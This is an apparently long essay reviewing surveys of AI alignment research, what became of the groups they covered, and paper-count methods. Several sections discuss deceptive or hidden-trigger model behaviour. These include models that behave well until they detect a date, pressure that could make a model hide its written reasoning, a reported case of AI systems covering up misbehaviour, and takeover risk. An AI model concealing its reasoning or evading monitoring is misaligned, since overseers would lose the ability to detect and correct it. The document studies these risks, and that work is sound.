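Beliefs about when AGI will arrive matter most for judging MIRI's more mathematical projects. Vanessa Kosoy was developing infra-Bayesianism, a theory of imprecise probability for agents that can't model the whole world, including themselves. Larsen gave it less than a 10% chance of connecting with deep learning in time, but said he would be much more optimistic with more time. A reader who expects AGI in 30 years could therefore accept all of Larsen's technical points and still want more people to work on infra-Bayesianism.

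Larsen also expected the number of safety researchers to keep growing exponentially until AGI. If the field doubled every year (an invented rate), one extra year would allow as much new work as all the previous years combined. He therefore wanted Anthropic to publish less of its interpretability research. He thought the research helped safety, but publishing it might also help other companies build AGI sooner. The argument fails if alignment needs a long series of ideas that one person must work through over ten years, because adding people wouldn't speed this up. Larsen said this would change his mind.

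Larsen thought the world would need a "pivotal act", meaning anything that moves it off its present course and makes a large positive difference far into the future. It could consist of many small actions, and he strongly opposed violent ones. If people could carry out a pivotal act without AI, he thought they should stop safety research and work on that instead, since the research nearly always adds something to capabilities. Otherwise, somebody has to align an AGI with little enough extra time and resources that the first developer will accept them. He put about 80% on alignment adding more than a year to development, so he thought cooperation to slow AI down was necessary in any case.

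Larsen thought the hard part of alignment was getting a deep-learning system to have the intended goals and keeping it from becoming deceptive. Larsen criticized Aligned AI, Anthropic's work on language models, CHAI, Hadfield-Menell, OpenAI and Truthful AI, in some form, for not addressing this. All six criticisms rest on the same judgement, so someone who rejects it should discount them all.

In the argument against CLR, Larsen compared a chance of under 1% for extreme suffering with one of about 70% for extinction, and concluded that extreme suffering wasn't worth prioritising. That comparison also needs a judgement about how bad each outcome would be. A reader replied that a future of extreme suffering might be several orders of magnitude worse than extinction. If the chances were 1% and 70%, it would matter more once it was over 70 times as bad.

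### Objections from readers

Krueger called the lack of academic groups "a pretty glaring oversight". Lifland answered that he and his coauthor had meant no malice but didn't know most of this work or the reasons for it. He offered to add short descriptions if the groups sent them. Another reader found it unfair to ask professors to explain research they had already published.

Larsen then spent about two hours on academic papers and websites. He could summarise the work quickly but found it hard to tell why the researchers were doing it. One commenter thought he was asking the wrong question, because some research done without existential risk in mind is more relevant to it than research meant to address it. The commenter concluded that the field should judge research by its technical content, not its motives.

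This objection is serious for a survey that asks why researchers do their work. Academics rarely explain in a paper how their results might prevent a catastrophe, so a survey that looks for such explanations will miss their work. But readers still need a reason to pick out a few relevant papers from the thousands that machine-learning researchers publish. A surveyor can supply that reason, as Hendrycks and Mazeika did for adversarial training, as long as readers know whose argument it is.

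Another commenter objected that DeepMind, which had more than 20 people on alignment and had worked on it for years, got a slightly less detailed entry than Team Shard, a few people who had started that spring. Larsen and Lifland had warned that the length of an entry reflected how much they knew about the group. The commenter suggested adding each group's staff count and age to the table, and the final version includes both for most groups.

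Readers also disputed the credit for one of Team Shard's ideas. Team Shard argued that reward is a signal that reinforces some of a system's habits, not a goal that the system adopts, so developers should treat it as a way to teach values. One reader said that well-informed people had known this for at least five years, while another doubted that anyone had established it rigorously. Larsen kept the point and added that it wasn't new.

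Most general reactions were positive. One reader planned to send the post to newcomers, another had often seen people link to it, and LessWrong's editors featured it after waiting for the revisions to settle. One reader suggested turning it into a shared document with the best arguments for and against each approach, but nobody seems to have done so. When the first *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* came out in November 2023, it described existing overviews of the field as mostly too old to be useful guides. By then, Larsen had moved into AI policy. In a later podcast, *Technical alignment overview w/ Thomas Larsen*, Pour asked him for an updated overview, which they organised by research area instead of by group.

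## What became of the surveyed groups and research lines

The 2022 overview described 24 groups and projects as they stood that summer. By late 2026 one of them had closed and another had almost stopped operating. Many others had new names, new employers or new plans. Enough time has also passed to check some of Larsen's judgements about which work would help.

### The groups that changed most

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) closed on 16 April 2024. In its closing statement, FHI described growing administrative trouble at Oxford. The Faculty of Philosophy froze FHI's fundraising and hiring from 2020, and in late 2023 decided not to renew the remaining contracts. The overview had listed FHI for its work with DeepMind on causal models of agents' incentives. Tom Everitt, one of the researchers, still worked at DeepMind in 2025, according to that year's shallow review by Arb Research.

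ARC's evaluations team, which had grown out of Beth Barnes's project, became a separate non-profit called METR in December 2023. METR's list of updates shows that in 2026 it tested new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before their release. By August 2026 it had also raised about $71 million in commitments over six months.

In September 2023, Ought announced that it had spun off its research assistant, Elicit, as a separate company (Ought, 2023). Ought sold its intellectual property to the new company, transferred most of its staff there, and expected to do very little for the next few years. It kept a stake in Elicit and might resume work if the company makes money.

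Conjecture had hoped in 2022 to speed up alignment research with language models that only predict text. By November 2023, according to the *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, it was working on "cognitive emulation", which restricts AI to imitating human ways of reasoning. It hoped these limited systems would help people deal with AGI and make a ban on less limited ones easier to pass. Its founder, Connor Leahy, ran the company until 2026 and is now US director of ControlAI, a non-profit working to prevent extinction from superintelligence, according to Wikipedia's *Connor Leahy*. Encultured was still making its video game in November 2023.

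OpenAI named its plan for automated alignment research Superalignment and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured. By December 2024, the *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* had moved the team's name to a list of inactive work. A reader cited press reports that the team had been dissolved and that Jan Leike and others had left, and asked whether the team itself was gone. One of the reviewers replied that OpenAI's Alignment Science team was continuing relevant work. A year later, Arb Research found several safety teams at OpenAI but "no named successor to Superalignment" and no public alignment agenda. By then, Leike was at Anthropic.

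### All 24 entries

The table uses the groups' own announcements where possible, and otherwise mostly the shallow reviews of 2023, 2024 and 2025. The reviewers used only public information and spent about two hours on each entry in 2025. A reader found invented titles among the papers the 2025 review listed for one company, so small counts from that review need some caution. For CHAI, the latest evidence is *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025), by one of its postdocs. Where the latest evidence is from 2023, the group may well have continued or changed since.

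| Entry in 2022 | Outcome | What happened | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned AI | Continued | Had solved a toy version of its problem | 2023 review |
| ARC | Split, changed direction | Evaluations team became METR; theorists now try to explain how networks compute their answers | *Returning to ARC*, 2026 |
| Anthropic | Continued | Publishes alignment research on its own and other developers' models | Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, July 2026 |
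| Brain-like AGI safety | Continued | Studies how brain circuits produce social instincts | 2025 review |
| Center for AI Safety | Continued | Dan Hendrycks and others study the values that language models develop | 2025 review |
| CHAI | Continued | Still worked on learning rewards from people in 2023 | Postdoc's taxonomy, 2025 |
| CLR | Continued | About 15 staff, working on cooperative AI | 2023 review |
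| Conjecture | Changed direction | Moved to cognitive emulation; founder left in 2026 | Wikipedia |
| David Krueger | Moved | Went from Cambridge to Mila, an institute in Montreal | 2024 review |
| DeepMind | Continued | Alignment team had about 40 people by 2023 | 2025 review |
| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | Continued | Lab also attacks current models to find their failures | 2023 review |
| Encultured | Continued | Still making its game | 2023 appendices |
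| Externalized reasoning oversight | Merged, renamed | Tamera Lanham took it to Anthropic; now usually "chain-of-thought monitoring" | 2025 review |
| FHI | Closed | Causal research continued at DeepMind and elsewhere | FHI, 2024 |
| FAR | Changed direction | Turned mainly to robustness; grew from 10 people to 25 in a year | 2024 review |
| MIRI | Changed direction | Put policy ahead of technical research | 2024 review |
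| Jacob Steinhardt | Changed direction | Works on finding out what models know but don't report | 2025 review |
| OpenAI | Reorganised | Superalignment came and went; other safety teams remain | 2025 review |
| Ought | Nearly closed | Elicit became a company | Ought, 2023 |
| Redwood Research | Changed direction | Studies how to use models safely without trusting them | METR, October 2026 |
| Sam Bowman | Merged | Joined Anthropic | 2025 review |
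| Selection theorems | Renamed | Continued as research on natural abstractions | 2025 review |
| Team Shard | Merged | Turned to steering models through their internal activity; Alex Turner joined DeepMind | 2025 review |
| Truthful AI | Changed direction | Owain Evans went on to lie detection and monitoring models' reasoning | 2025 review |

### Whether interpretability scales

Larsen wrote that Anthropic's interpretability research "seems like it won't scale up to AGI", but gave no probability. He thought networks were hard to interpret mainly because of their size. An example of networks becoming easier to interpret as they grew would have changed his mind.

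Paul Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he imagines giving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 simple, randomly chosen maths problems. The model solves most of them, but nobody can predict its success rate by analysing how it works. He writes that a large language model is still "a giant black box of incomprehensible arithmetic". He contrasts this with billiard balls that unexpectedly gather on one side of a table, which physicists can eventually explain well enough for their calculations to match the experiment.

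ARC has been applying its own methods to far smaller systems. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes an attempt to estimate how often a model fails when failures are too rare to find by testing. If a model failed on one in a billion inputs, for example, a million random tests would have about a 99.9% chance of missing the failure. The failure could still become common in use, for instance if the model behaves well until it detects that the year is 2032. Hilton's team tried to estimate such probabilities from the internals of transformers with one to four layers. In 2026 ARC launched a contest to improve its estimates for random multilayer perceptrons, a very simple type of network.

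Researchers have applied partial methods to large models. One of these, sparse coding, breaks a network's internal activity into a small number of features that researchers hope people can recognise as concepts. The 2024 review lists work that used it on GPT-4, and the *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* lists 44 papers and posts on it, more than for any other kind of interpretability. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* lists detecting hidden goals as one use for the lightweight tools that Nanda and others now favour.

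Larsen therefore seems right so far about complete explanations. He was too pessimistic if he meant that interpretability would be useless for large models. But finding some features in GPT-4 doesn't show that larger networks are easier to understand, or that the tools would detect a deceptive model.

ARC is betting that this can change. In 2022 it wanted a reporter that would reveal what a model knows, but a visitor's account, *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), says it was hard to see how to turn that idea into experiments. ARC now hopes to:

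1. Find explanations of why a network behaves as it does in training.
2. Use them to predict how it will behave in new situations.
3. Use the predictions to define a better training objective.

Christiano thinks it very likely that good explanations exist, but less than 50% likely that finding one is not much harder than training the network. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete, and expects its work over the next few years to cut the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a good chance ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

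### Whether deep learning leads to AGI

Larsen gave about 95% to deep learning scaling to AGI, and Lifland gave over 80%. This is the judgement that has held up best.

Christiano described a possible route to human-level AI in 2016, before the invention of the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. He thought a large neural network might copy fast human thinking, and might reach human level with memory, attention and some form of reinforcement learning added. Rereading this in 2026, he finds it a good description of current AI. He suspects that the changes still needed for broadly superhuman AI will be smaller than those of the past ten years.

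Claims that the method had stopped producing progress have also held up poorly. In late 2024, some commentators argued that developers had run out of useful data or that the next models would be no big advance. Around the same time, OpenAI's o3 raised the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, from 2% to 25%. Later models have scored far higher.

The main argument against expecting deep learning to reach AGI is that the last steps may need a different algorithm. Vanessa Kosoy commented on the 2024 review that she didn't expect plain language models to transform the world, and that if they did, it would be because they were implicitly doing reinforcement learning. Developers have since used much more reinforcement learning, so her view fits recent progress too. Research on brain-like AGI also assumes a learning method that nobody has invented yet. Larsen gave about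 a 30% chance that AGI would be brain-like. This is consistent with his 95% for deep learning only if deep learning could reach AGI even when another method reaches it first, or if some brain-like systems count as deep learning.

What counts as AGI also remains undecided. Christiano treats broadly superhuman AI as still in the future. Even a clear success would be only slight evidence that Larsen's forecast was better calibrated than Lifland's, because Larsen's 95% is at most about 1.2 times Lifland's figure (0.95/0.80).

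### Whether to read a model's reasoning

Tamera Lanham's 2022 project was to have a model reason in readable text so that an overseer could check it for deception. Larsen called this "worth exploring more" and gave no probability. Lifland found it promising, especially if AGI came soon from something like the language models of the time.

In 2022, chain-of-thought monitoring was roughly one person's work for a summer, though others were interested. According to the 2024 review, models' written reasoning was at least partly faithful to how they reached their answers. The 2025 review lists 17 papers and posts on chain-of-thought monitoring from a single year, with contributors from several major developers.

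Larsen had already seen the main threat, which was that training that only rewards good results may push a model towards reasoning people can't read, because English isn't the most efficient language for an AI to think in. Training it to predict ordinary text pushes it towards readable reasoning. The 2024 review warned that language models could lose their safety properties because their training, which had previously involved little reinforcement learning, was starting to use more.

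Anthropic's version of the plan in 2023 was to penalise reasoning that looked dangerous or discard the models that produced it. A penalty creates a direct incentive to hide such reasoning. Discarding models creates a weaker one, but developers who keep adjusting their methods until the reasoning looks safe may still end up with a model that only appears safe. In October 2026 METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. This doesn't prove that they disguise their reasoning, but it makes it riskier to assume that they won't.

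The work has clearly passed the low bar of being "worth exploring". Nobody yet knows whether the reasoning will stay readable and honest in much more capable models. John Wentworth also pointed out in 2022 that an AI might do terrible damage without having any deceptive thoughts, for example by using the Earth for some other purpose. An overseer looking only for deception wouldn't notice this.

### Whether AI-assisted research needs slow progress

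Larsen thought OpenAI's plan to automate alignment research "relies on very slow takeoff speeds", again without giving a probability. Takeoff is AI's improvement from roughly human level to far beyond it.

A small calculation shows what the plan needs. Let W be the number of years, at the present pace, between AI becoming useful for alignment research and becoming too dangerous to use. If AI speeds up alignment research by a factor of a and its own development by a factor of c, people get

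W × a / c

years' worth of alignment research done in time. With W = 4, a = 3 and c = 2, that is six years' worth. With a = 2 and c = 4 it is only two. So progress doesn't have to be slow if alignment research speeds up even more, but a sudden jump in c would ruin the plan.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that there is at least some period when AI is useful for alignment research but not yet too dangerous to use. ARC's researchers already use AI extensively, and ARC is hiring someone to automate more of their work. Christiano doesn't think existing systems will take over.

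Other evidence supports Larsen. The 2023 review noted that the big laboratories were counting on scalable oversight, which assumes that AI's abilities won't make huge jumps. METR reviewed Anthropic's assessments of the risks from automated research and development twice in 2026, so a high c is now a practical concern. Christiano also expects AI to be weakest at the work alignment needs most. AI's conceptual research may remain "slop" that looks good in the short term, and people may struggle to check its answers in unfamiliar areas quickly enough to use them.

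Nobody knows how long the useful period will last. OpenAI's Superalignment project left the question open because the original team broke up long before it could test the whole plan.

### The graveyard of 2023

*Appendices to the live agendas*, which accompanied the first shallow review, lists research lines that seemed dead. The reviewers called the list a graveyard, but their notes name successors to many of the lines.

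| Apparently abandoned | Survived in another form |
|---|---|
| Ambitious value learning (?) | Iterated amplification → critiques and recursive reward modelling |
| Market-making, a proposal by Hubinger | Debate → critiques and externalised reasoning oversight |
| Logical inductors | Impact measures and side effects → "power aversion" |
| Quantilizers | HCH → a plan for an AI to work out its own goal (QACI) |
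| Redwood's interpretability work (?) | Provably beneficial AI → open agency architecture and provably safe systems |
| Robots that communicate their objectives | Aligning narrowly superhuman models → scalable oversight (?) |
| Automatically proposing explanations of a network's parts | Oracle AI and tool AI → language models |
| EleutherAI's assistants for alignment research | |

The list also includes a project by junior MIRI researchers and points to one of them, Hebbar, whose later work appears in the main review. The question marks are the reviewers' own.

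Some of the abandoned research lines survived in part. The same review listed "mild optimisation", the aim behind quantilizers, as active with perhaps two people, and the 2025 review found four papers or posts on it. Automatic explanation also returned, in AI tools that describe what parts of a network respond to. Logical induction was a finished mathematical result, so a lack of new papers doesn't make it wrong or useless.

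Some of the surviving research lines were also weaker than a list of their successors suggests. The appendix lists "power aversion" as the new name for impact measures but describes the state of research on it as unknown. The Superalignment team was supposed to build recursive reward modelling as one of its tools, but the team was gone within about a year. Debate did better and was back under its own name in 2025, with six papers or posts.

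### Why survival proves little

Organisations and research lines can end for reasons unrelated to whether their ideas were good. FHI's statement attributes its closure to troubles with the faculty, not to failed research. Omission from a later survey is also weak evidence against a research line. The 2024 review found no public output under the name "externalised reasoning oversight", but a year later chain-of-thought monitoring was one of the busier areas. According to Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Methodology*, the reviewers moved lines without public output to a separate list and checked most of them with the people involved. It still warns readers not to infer much from a missing name.

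Research can also survive because companies need it to make good products. In 2025 more than 500 people were improving models' behaviour by training on their outputs, and most of the AI industry was paying for this work. In 2023 the reviewers had to write the safety argument for it themselves, because they hadn't seen any of the companies they named state it. Christiano worries that a model penalised for bad behaviour may just learn to avoid getting caught.

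When Elicit became a company, it had more than 200,000 users a month, including people at drug companies. Its popularity shows that researchers want the product but doesn't settle Lifland's doubt about whether speeding up science in general is good.

Factored cognition, the idea of splitting up hard questions, may have become a way to make AI more capable, though Christiano meant it to help human supervisors. The 2024 review raises the possibility that OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, was "the revenge of factored cognition".

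METR has the strongest record of the groups that first appeared in the 2022 overview. It has built its tests, and developers give it access to unreleased models, so parts of the route that Larsen and Lifland described have worked. But the route also needs developers to slow down or change course when the results are bad, and METR's level of activity isn't evidence that they do.

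## Counts of papers and people as a check on coverage

The surveys mostly listed groups and topics that their authors already knew about. Counting papers and people is one way to check how much they missed, but the count depends heavily on what one includes. Two studies published 14 months apart counted about 360 papers and 15,197 papers.

### Two definitions of a safety paper

Riedel and Deibel (2020), in *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, used the narrower definition. TAI is transformative AI, which would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Riedel and Deibel asked safety organisations for lists of publications and searched earlier reviews, including Larks's, *ARCHES* and the newsletter's database. They included only papers that helped make TAI safe and were written for that purpose, and left out any that would probably have been written without that aim.

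The database was meant to be nearly complete only for formally written research from 17 organisations between 2016 and 2020, which came to about 360 items. It also has about 570 other items, such as older papers, blog posts and work from outside those organisations.

Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, counted papers by topic, whatever the authors' reasons for writing them. They worked at CSET, which had already sorted scientific papers into clusters according to which papers cite each other. They narrowed these clusters down in four steps:

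1. They chose keywords for robustness, interpretability and reward learning, in which a system learns its goal from people.
2. They found 42 clusters in which at least 5% of the papers contained a keyword and at least half were about AI.
3. They read 20 to 30 titles from each cluster and kept 13 clusters.
4. They read a random sample of titles and abstracts, and kept the 8 clusters in which at least 40% of the papers seemed relevant.

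| Area | Clusters | Papers | Relevant papers, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 3 | 6,154 | 5,600 |
| Interpretability | 2 | 5,004 | 4,200 |
| Reward learning | 3 | 4,039 | 2,500–2,900 |
| Total | 8 | 15,197 | 12,400–12,700 |

The last column shows the size of each cluster multiplied by the share of its papers that Toner and Acharya judged relevant. It has a range because their main text and appendix give different shares for two of the reward learning clusters.

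Most of the gap between the two totals comes from their different definitions. The largest cluster has 4,406 papers, nearly all about adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model. Riedel and Deibel used this topic to explain why they had a rule about motivation, since most people who work on it do so for other reasons.

Even the larger total is about 0.8% of the 1.9 million papers in clusters that are mostly about AI. CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) found in *Still a drop in the bucket*, using data to the end of 2023, that safety research had grown fast but was still a very small share of AI research.

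Neither study is a fully independent check on the surveys. Riedel and Deibel found many of their papers through earlier surveys. Toner and Acharya took their three areas from DeepMind's 2018 classification, the literature review by Everitt and colleagues, and a list of topics from Open Philanthropy, so they were unlikely to discover an area that all three sources omitted. Toner and Acharya also left out "distributional shift" as a keyword because researchers use the term throughout machine learning. ETO later wrote its own definition of safety research because the field has no accepted one.

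### A fall in 2020 that may not have happened

Riedel and Deibel found 73 formal technical papers from their 17 organisations in 2019 but only 50 in 2020. The drop was much smaller when they included other organisations (92 to 82), and the count rose when they included blog posts (125 to 161). They couldn't explain the drop. The pandemic might have reduced output, or they might not have found the newest papers yet. They warned readers against drawing strong conclusions from any of their data.

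*A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research* (Kirchner, Smith and colleagues, 2022) makes the second explanation look more plausible. The team started from Riedel and Deibel's database and added articles from other bibliographies and the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research. They saw a similar fall on arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review. Many of the lists they had used dated from 2020 or earlier.

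To find the missing papers, Kirchner and colleagues trained a simple statistical model to distinguish alignment articles from other articles that those articles cited. They then used it to score arXiv papers on AI and added those that scored above 75%. With these papers included, the count rose rapidly instead of falling. This doesn't fully settle the earlier puzzle, because Riedel and Deibel had seen no drop in papers on governance and forecasting, which should have been just as hard to find. The model also selects papers that resemble known alignment work, so it could miss relevant research that uses different language.

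### How clustering finds subfields

Kirchner and colleagues also wanted to know which subfields would appear if nobody chose the headings in advance. They used a language model called SPECTER to turn the title and abstract of each article into a list of 768 numbers, with similar articles getting similar lists. They then used the k-means algorithm to group articles whose lists were close together.

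To see how k-means works, suppose four articles have the numbers 1, 2, 8 and 9, and we ask for two clusters with starting centres at 1 and 2.

1. Each article joins the nearest centre, which gives the clusters {1} and {2, 8, 9}.
2. Each centre moves to the average of its cluster, so the centres are now 1 and about 6.3.
3. The article at 2 is now closer to the first centre, so the clusters become {1, 2} and {8, 9}.
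4. The centres move to 1.5 and 8.5. No article changes cluster after that, so the algorithm stops.

Researchers still have to choose the number of clusters. One method is to add up the squared distance from each article to the centre of its cluster, Σ‖x − c‖². In the example, this total is 50 with one cluster, 1 with two, 0.5 with three and 0 with four. A third cluster reduces the total by only 0.5, so two is a sensible choice. Kirchner and colleagues used this "elbow method" and got five clusters.

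Kirchner and colleagues named the algorithm's clusters by skimming the articles and looking at who had written the most in each. The table matches their names to the closest headings from the human surveys.

| Cluster | What it covers | Closest headings in the surveys |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alignment | Systems that act in an environment, usually trained by reinforcement learning | Side effects, reward hacking and safe exploration in *Concrete Problems* |
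| Alignment foundations | Basic concepts and formal theory | MIRI's agent foundations; Nanda's deconfusion |
| Tool alignment | Systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models | Parts of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* |
| AI governance | Politics, economics, military uses and ethics | Christiano's "pay the alignment tax" and "cope with impacts" |
| Value alignment | Working out what people want and stopping AI from acting against it | MIRI's value specification; Shah's value learning |

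The foundations and value alignment clusters match the human headings well. The division between agents and tools was not a main one in any of the surveys, and it separates some work that they put together. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) gives examples of research for each cluster. It lists assistance games under agents, whereas Shah had put them under value learning, and it lists adversarial training under both agents and tools.

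Inner alignment has no cluster of its own. This is only weak evidence against using it as a heading, because five clusters divide the articles very coarsely, and those on inner alignment could be spread over several clusters.

Kirchner and colleagues found that the foundations cluster contained most of the field's seminal work but had few links to the applied clusters. Some of this isolation may come from the data, because most foundations work was on the Alignment Forum, and differences in format between forum posts and formal papers affect SPECTER's embeddings. The papers Kirchner and colleagues added later also filled some of the gap between foundations and agent alignment.

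A few prolific people also wrote much of the foundations work. In *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), Stephen McAleese fitted a formula to six months of Alignment Forum posts, which estimates that about 80/X^2.3 people wrote X posts. That gives about 80 people with one post, 16 with two and 6 with three. John Wentworth wrote far more posts than anyone else. Someone counting posts could easily think his research was one of the field's larger programmes, although it involved about two people according to the 2022 overview.

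### Leech's estimate for academia

In *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020), Gavin Leech argued that people who counted only dedicated safety groups were underestimating how much safety work was being done. Academia is so large that even a small overlap with AGI safety could add up to a lot. The argument holds only if at least some research on current systems helps with aligning AGI, directly or indirectly.

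Leech estimated that 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists worked on AI. The share of their work relevant to AGI safety is

SR = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

where C is the share of AI work on capabilities and S the share on short-term safety. CS is the share of capabilities work that overlaps with short-term safety, and SL is the share of short-term safety work that overlaps with long-term safety. Leech put guesses for all four in a linked model and said that none of them was obvious.

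If C is 90%, S is 2%, CS is 5% and SL is 10% (values invented for illustration), then SR is 0.0045 + 0.002, or 0.65%. A field of 90,000 people would then do as much relevant work as 585 full-time researchers. Leech assumed that this work was 80% less useful than dedicated work, which leaves the equivalent of 117 dedicated researchers. He counted about 110 AI researchers in Larks's 2019 review, so with these values academia would contribute about as much as the whole dedicated field.

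The result depends heavily on the 80% figure. Vojta Kovařík commented that not knowing about existential risk might make someone's work on a relevant topic only 10% less useful, but that 98% less useful would not be too surprising either.

| Discount on academic work | Equivalent in dedicated researchers |
|---|---|
| 10% | 527 |
| 80% (Leech) | 117 |
| 98% | 12 |

SL matters just as much, because it multiplies both parts of the formula. Lowering it from 10% to 1% would also reduce 117 to 12.

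Leech checked the idea by listing academic work that had turned out to be useful, such as AIXI, inverse reinforcement learning (inferring a goal from behaviour), empowerment and adversarial training. Some of these also appear in the surveys.

Buck Shlegeris was unconvinced by Leech's list because it had nine academic contributions from two decades, and two that dedicated groups had made in the previous year seemed more important to him. Leech replied that the nine were just ones he had happened to notice. Shlegeris gave Leech about a 30% chance of being roughly right, but thought the core problems probably needed people to focus on them. He guessed that dedicated groups did about 70% of the work, weighted by value. If 110 dedicated researchers did 70%, academia did as much as another 47 would have, so the discount in the invented example would have to be about 92%.

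Other commenters raised different problems:

- Benjamin Todd pointed out that most causes get indirect help from other fields. This makes AI safety a lower priority only if it gets more of that help than other causes do.
- Another commenter compared the argument to saying that animal welfare isn't neglected because many academics study animals.
- A large total can hide a gap. If safety needs both robustness and alignment, thousands of robustness papers can't make up for missing alignment work.
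- Academic research may also speed up capabilities more than safety.
- A commenter who was bringing AI into radiology clinics thought that over 90% of work on explaining models did very little to show how they actually work.

The last objection also applies to CSET's count. If the objection is right, fewer than about 420 of the 4,200 relevant interpretability papers would help much in understanding what a model computes.

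Leech later wrote that "the numbers are wrong and the argument is sound", which seems fair. The argument shows that a count of dedicated groups leaves out something useful, but the plausible discounts vary too widely for an estimate of how much.

Leech also expected academia to do more safety work over time, and perhaps far more than the dedicated groups. One commenter thought industry might do it instead. The commenter's guess looks better so far. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, safety work has increasingly moved to AI companies and to non-profits that have more resources than universities and can move faster.

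### What the 2022 overview leaves out

Larsen and Lifland covered few academics, even after adding several university labs at readers' request. How much they missed depends on which definition we use.

The overview omits few university groups if only full-time alignment researchers count. McAleese estimated that there were 277 full-time technical researchers in September 2022, with a range of 99 to 558. The overview omits two academic groups on his list, a lab at Carnegie Mellon and a group in Prague, which together had about five researchers. He also counted about 80 people outside the named groups, including students and independent researchers, and the overview covers some of them. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, he later estimated that there were about 600 technical researchers.

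The gap is larger if we count only papers written for the sake of safety. In Riedel and Deibel's data, 19 of the 92 formal technical papers from 2019 came from outside the 17 organisations, as did 32 of the 82 from 2020. A survey that covered only well-known organisations could therefore have missed about a fifth of the 2019 papers and two-fifths of the 2020 papers. The true shares may be higher, since Riedel and Deibel searched less thoroughly outside those organisations.

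The overview leaves out most of the 12,000 or more papers on relevant topics in CSET's clusters, but many of those papers weren't written to make advanced AI safe. Toner and Acharya thought much of the reward learning research had other aims, such as making robots respond better to individual users. They also suggested that Europe produced so much interpretability research partly because its data protection law might require companies to explain automated decisions.

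Counting papers can't show why a group did its work, because the counts rely on titles, abstracts and citations, which rarely give the reasons. Two teams could use the same method and cite the same papers, one to protect a spam filter and the other to test an idea for aligning AGI. Riedel and Deibel tried to judge motivation but admitted that this was subjective. They didn't require a paper to mention transformative AI, since some authors avoid the subject for the sake of appearances.

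## How the surveys described routes to impact

Readers have to rely on the surveys for the reasons behind the research, and the surveys differ a lot in whose reasons they give. For example, MIRI's staff explained their own plans, while Soares wrote both sides of imaginary conversations with other researchers.

The table compares the main surveys and adds the first shallow review. A dash in the last column means the survey mostly lists problems or areas, so it had few specific groups to misdescribe.

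| Survey | Unit listed | Intended reader | Who supplies the route | Assumptions listed? | Prospects scored? | Corrections invited? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, 2014 | Problem | Researchers | The researchers | Partly | No | – |
| Russell and colleagues, 2015 | Research area | Computer scientists | The authors, briefly | No | No | – |
| *Concrete Problems*, 2016 | Problem | Machine-learning researchers | The authors | No | No | – |
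| MIRI, 2016 | Problem | Researchers | The researchers | Yes, in a talk | No | – |
| Larks, 2016–2021 | Group | Donors | Mostly Larks | Rarely | No, but estimates reserves | Unclear |
| *Alignment Newsletter*, 2018–2022 | Paper | Alignment researchers | Each paper's authors, with separate opinions | Sometimes | No | Unclear |
| DeepMind, 2018 | Problem | Technical readers | The team, barely | No | No | – |
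| Christiano, 2019 | Problem | Conference audience | Christiano, for his own work | Partly | No | – |
| Shah's talk, 2020 | Research area | Conference audience | Shah | Partly | No | Unclear |
| Hubinger, 2020 | Plan | People who know the field | Hubinger | Yes, plan by plan | No | Warned of errors |
| *ARCHES*, 2020 | Research area | Technical researchers | The authors | Partly | Authors declined to rank | – |
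| Critch, 2020 | Research area | Researchers choosing an area | Critch | Partly | Yes, out of 10 | – |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2021 | Problem | Machine-learning researchers | The authors | No | Yes, from 1 to 3 | – |
| Nanda, 2021 | Research area | Newcomers | Nanda | Yes | No | Unclear |
| Soares, 2022 | Plan | Alignment researchers | Soares | Partly | Verdicts without numbers | Warned of errors |
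| Larsen and Lifland, 2022 | Group | Newcomers | Both | Yes, their own | In a few entries | Yes |
| First shallow review, 2023 | Research agenda | Researchers and funders | Both | Rarely | No | Yes |

Most of the scores apply to a route to impact that the surveyor supplied. Critch gave preference learning 1 out of 10 because companies would pay for it anyway, but the score doesn't measure the different route that someone working on it to prevent AI takeover has in mind. The main exception is Lifland's 0.003% for Ought, which applies to a route that Ought had itself argued for, process-based supervision.

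*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) asked researchers directly which direction would reduce existential risk most, what its theory of change was, and whether it could backfire. It also asked them not to defer to other people's opinions. Their answers state routes to impact explicitly, but they aren't strictly comparable because the questions changed between March 2023 and February 2024.

### Scalable oversight from 2016 to 2025

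The same line of research can appear under many names and with quite different reasons, as scalable oversight shows.

| Date | Survey | Name | Place | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2016 | *Concrete Problems* | Scalable oversight | One of five accident problems | Good feedback costs too much to give often |
| July 2016 | MIRI | Informed oversight | One of eight topics | A system may deceive its overseer |
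| 2019 | Christiano | Build a better teacher | Outer alignment | Developers could align the algorithms they already use |
| 2020 | Shah's talk | Iterated amplification, debate and recursive reward modelling | Outperforming human supervisors | Systems limited to human performance are less useful |
| May 2020 | Hubinger | The same methods | Whole plans | They might produce safe and competitive AI |
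| 2021 | Hendrycks and colleagues | No heading | Spread over other problems | People can't check some statements in time |
| December 2021 | Nanda | Iterated amplification and debate | Agendas to build safe AGI | They are incomplete plans worth testing |
| August 2022 | Larsen and Lifland | Scalable oversight | Problem that OpenAI and Ought work on | AI can help people judge AI, and later do alignment research |
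| November 2023 | First shallow review | Scalable oversight | "Make AI solve it" | People need help supervising models |
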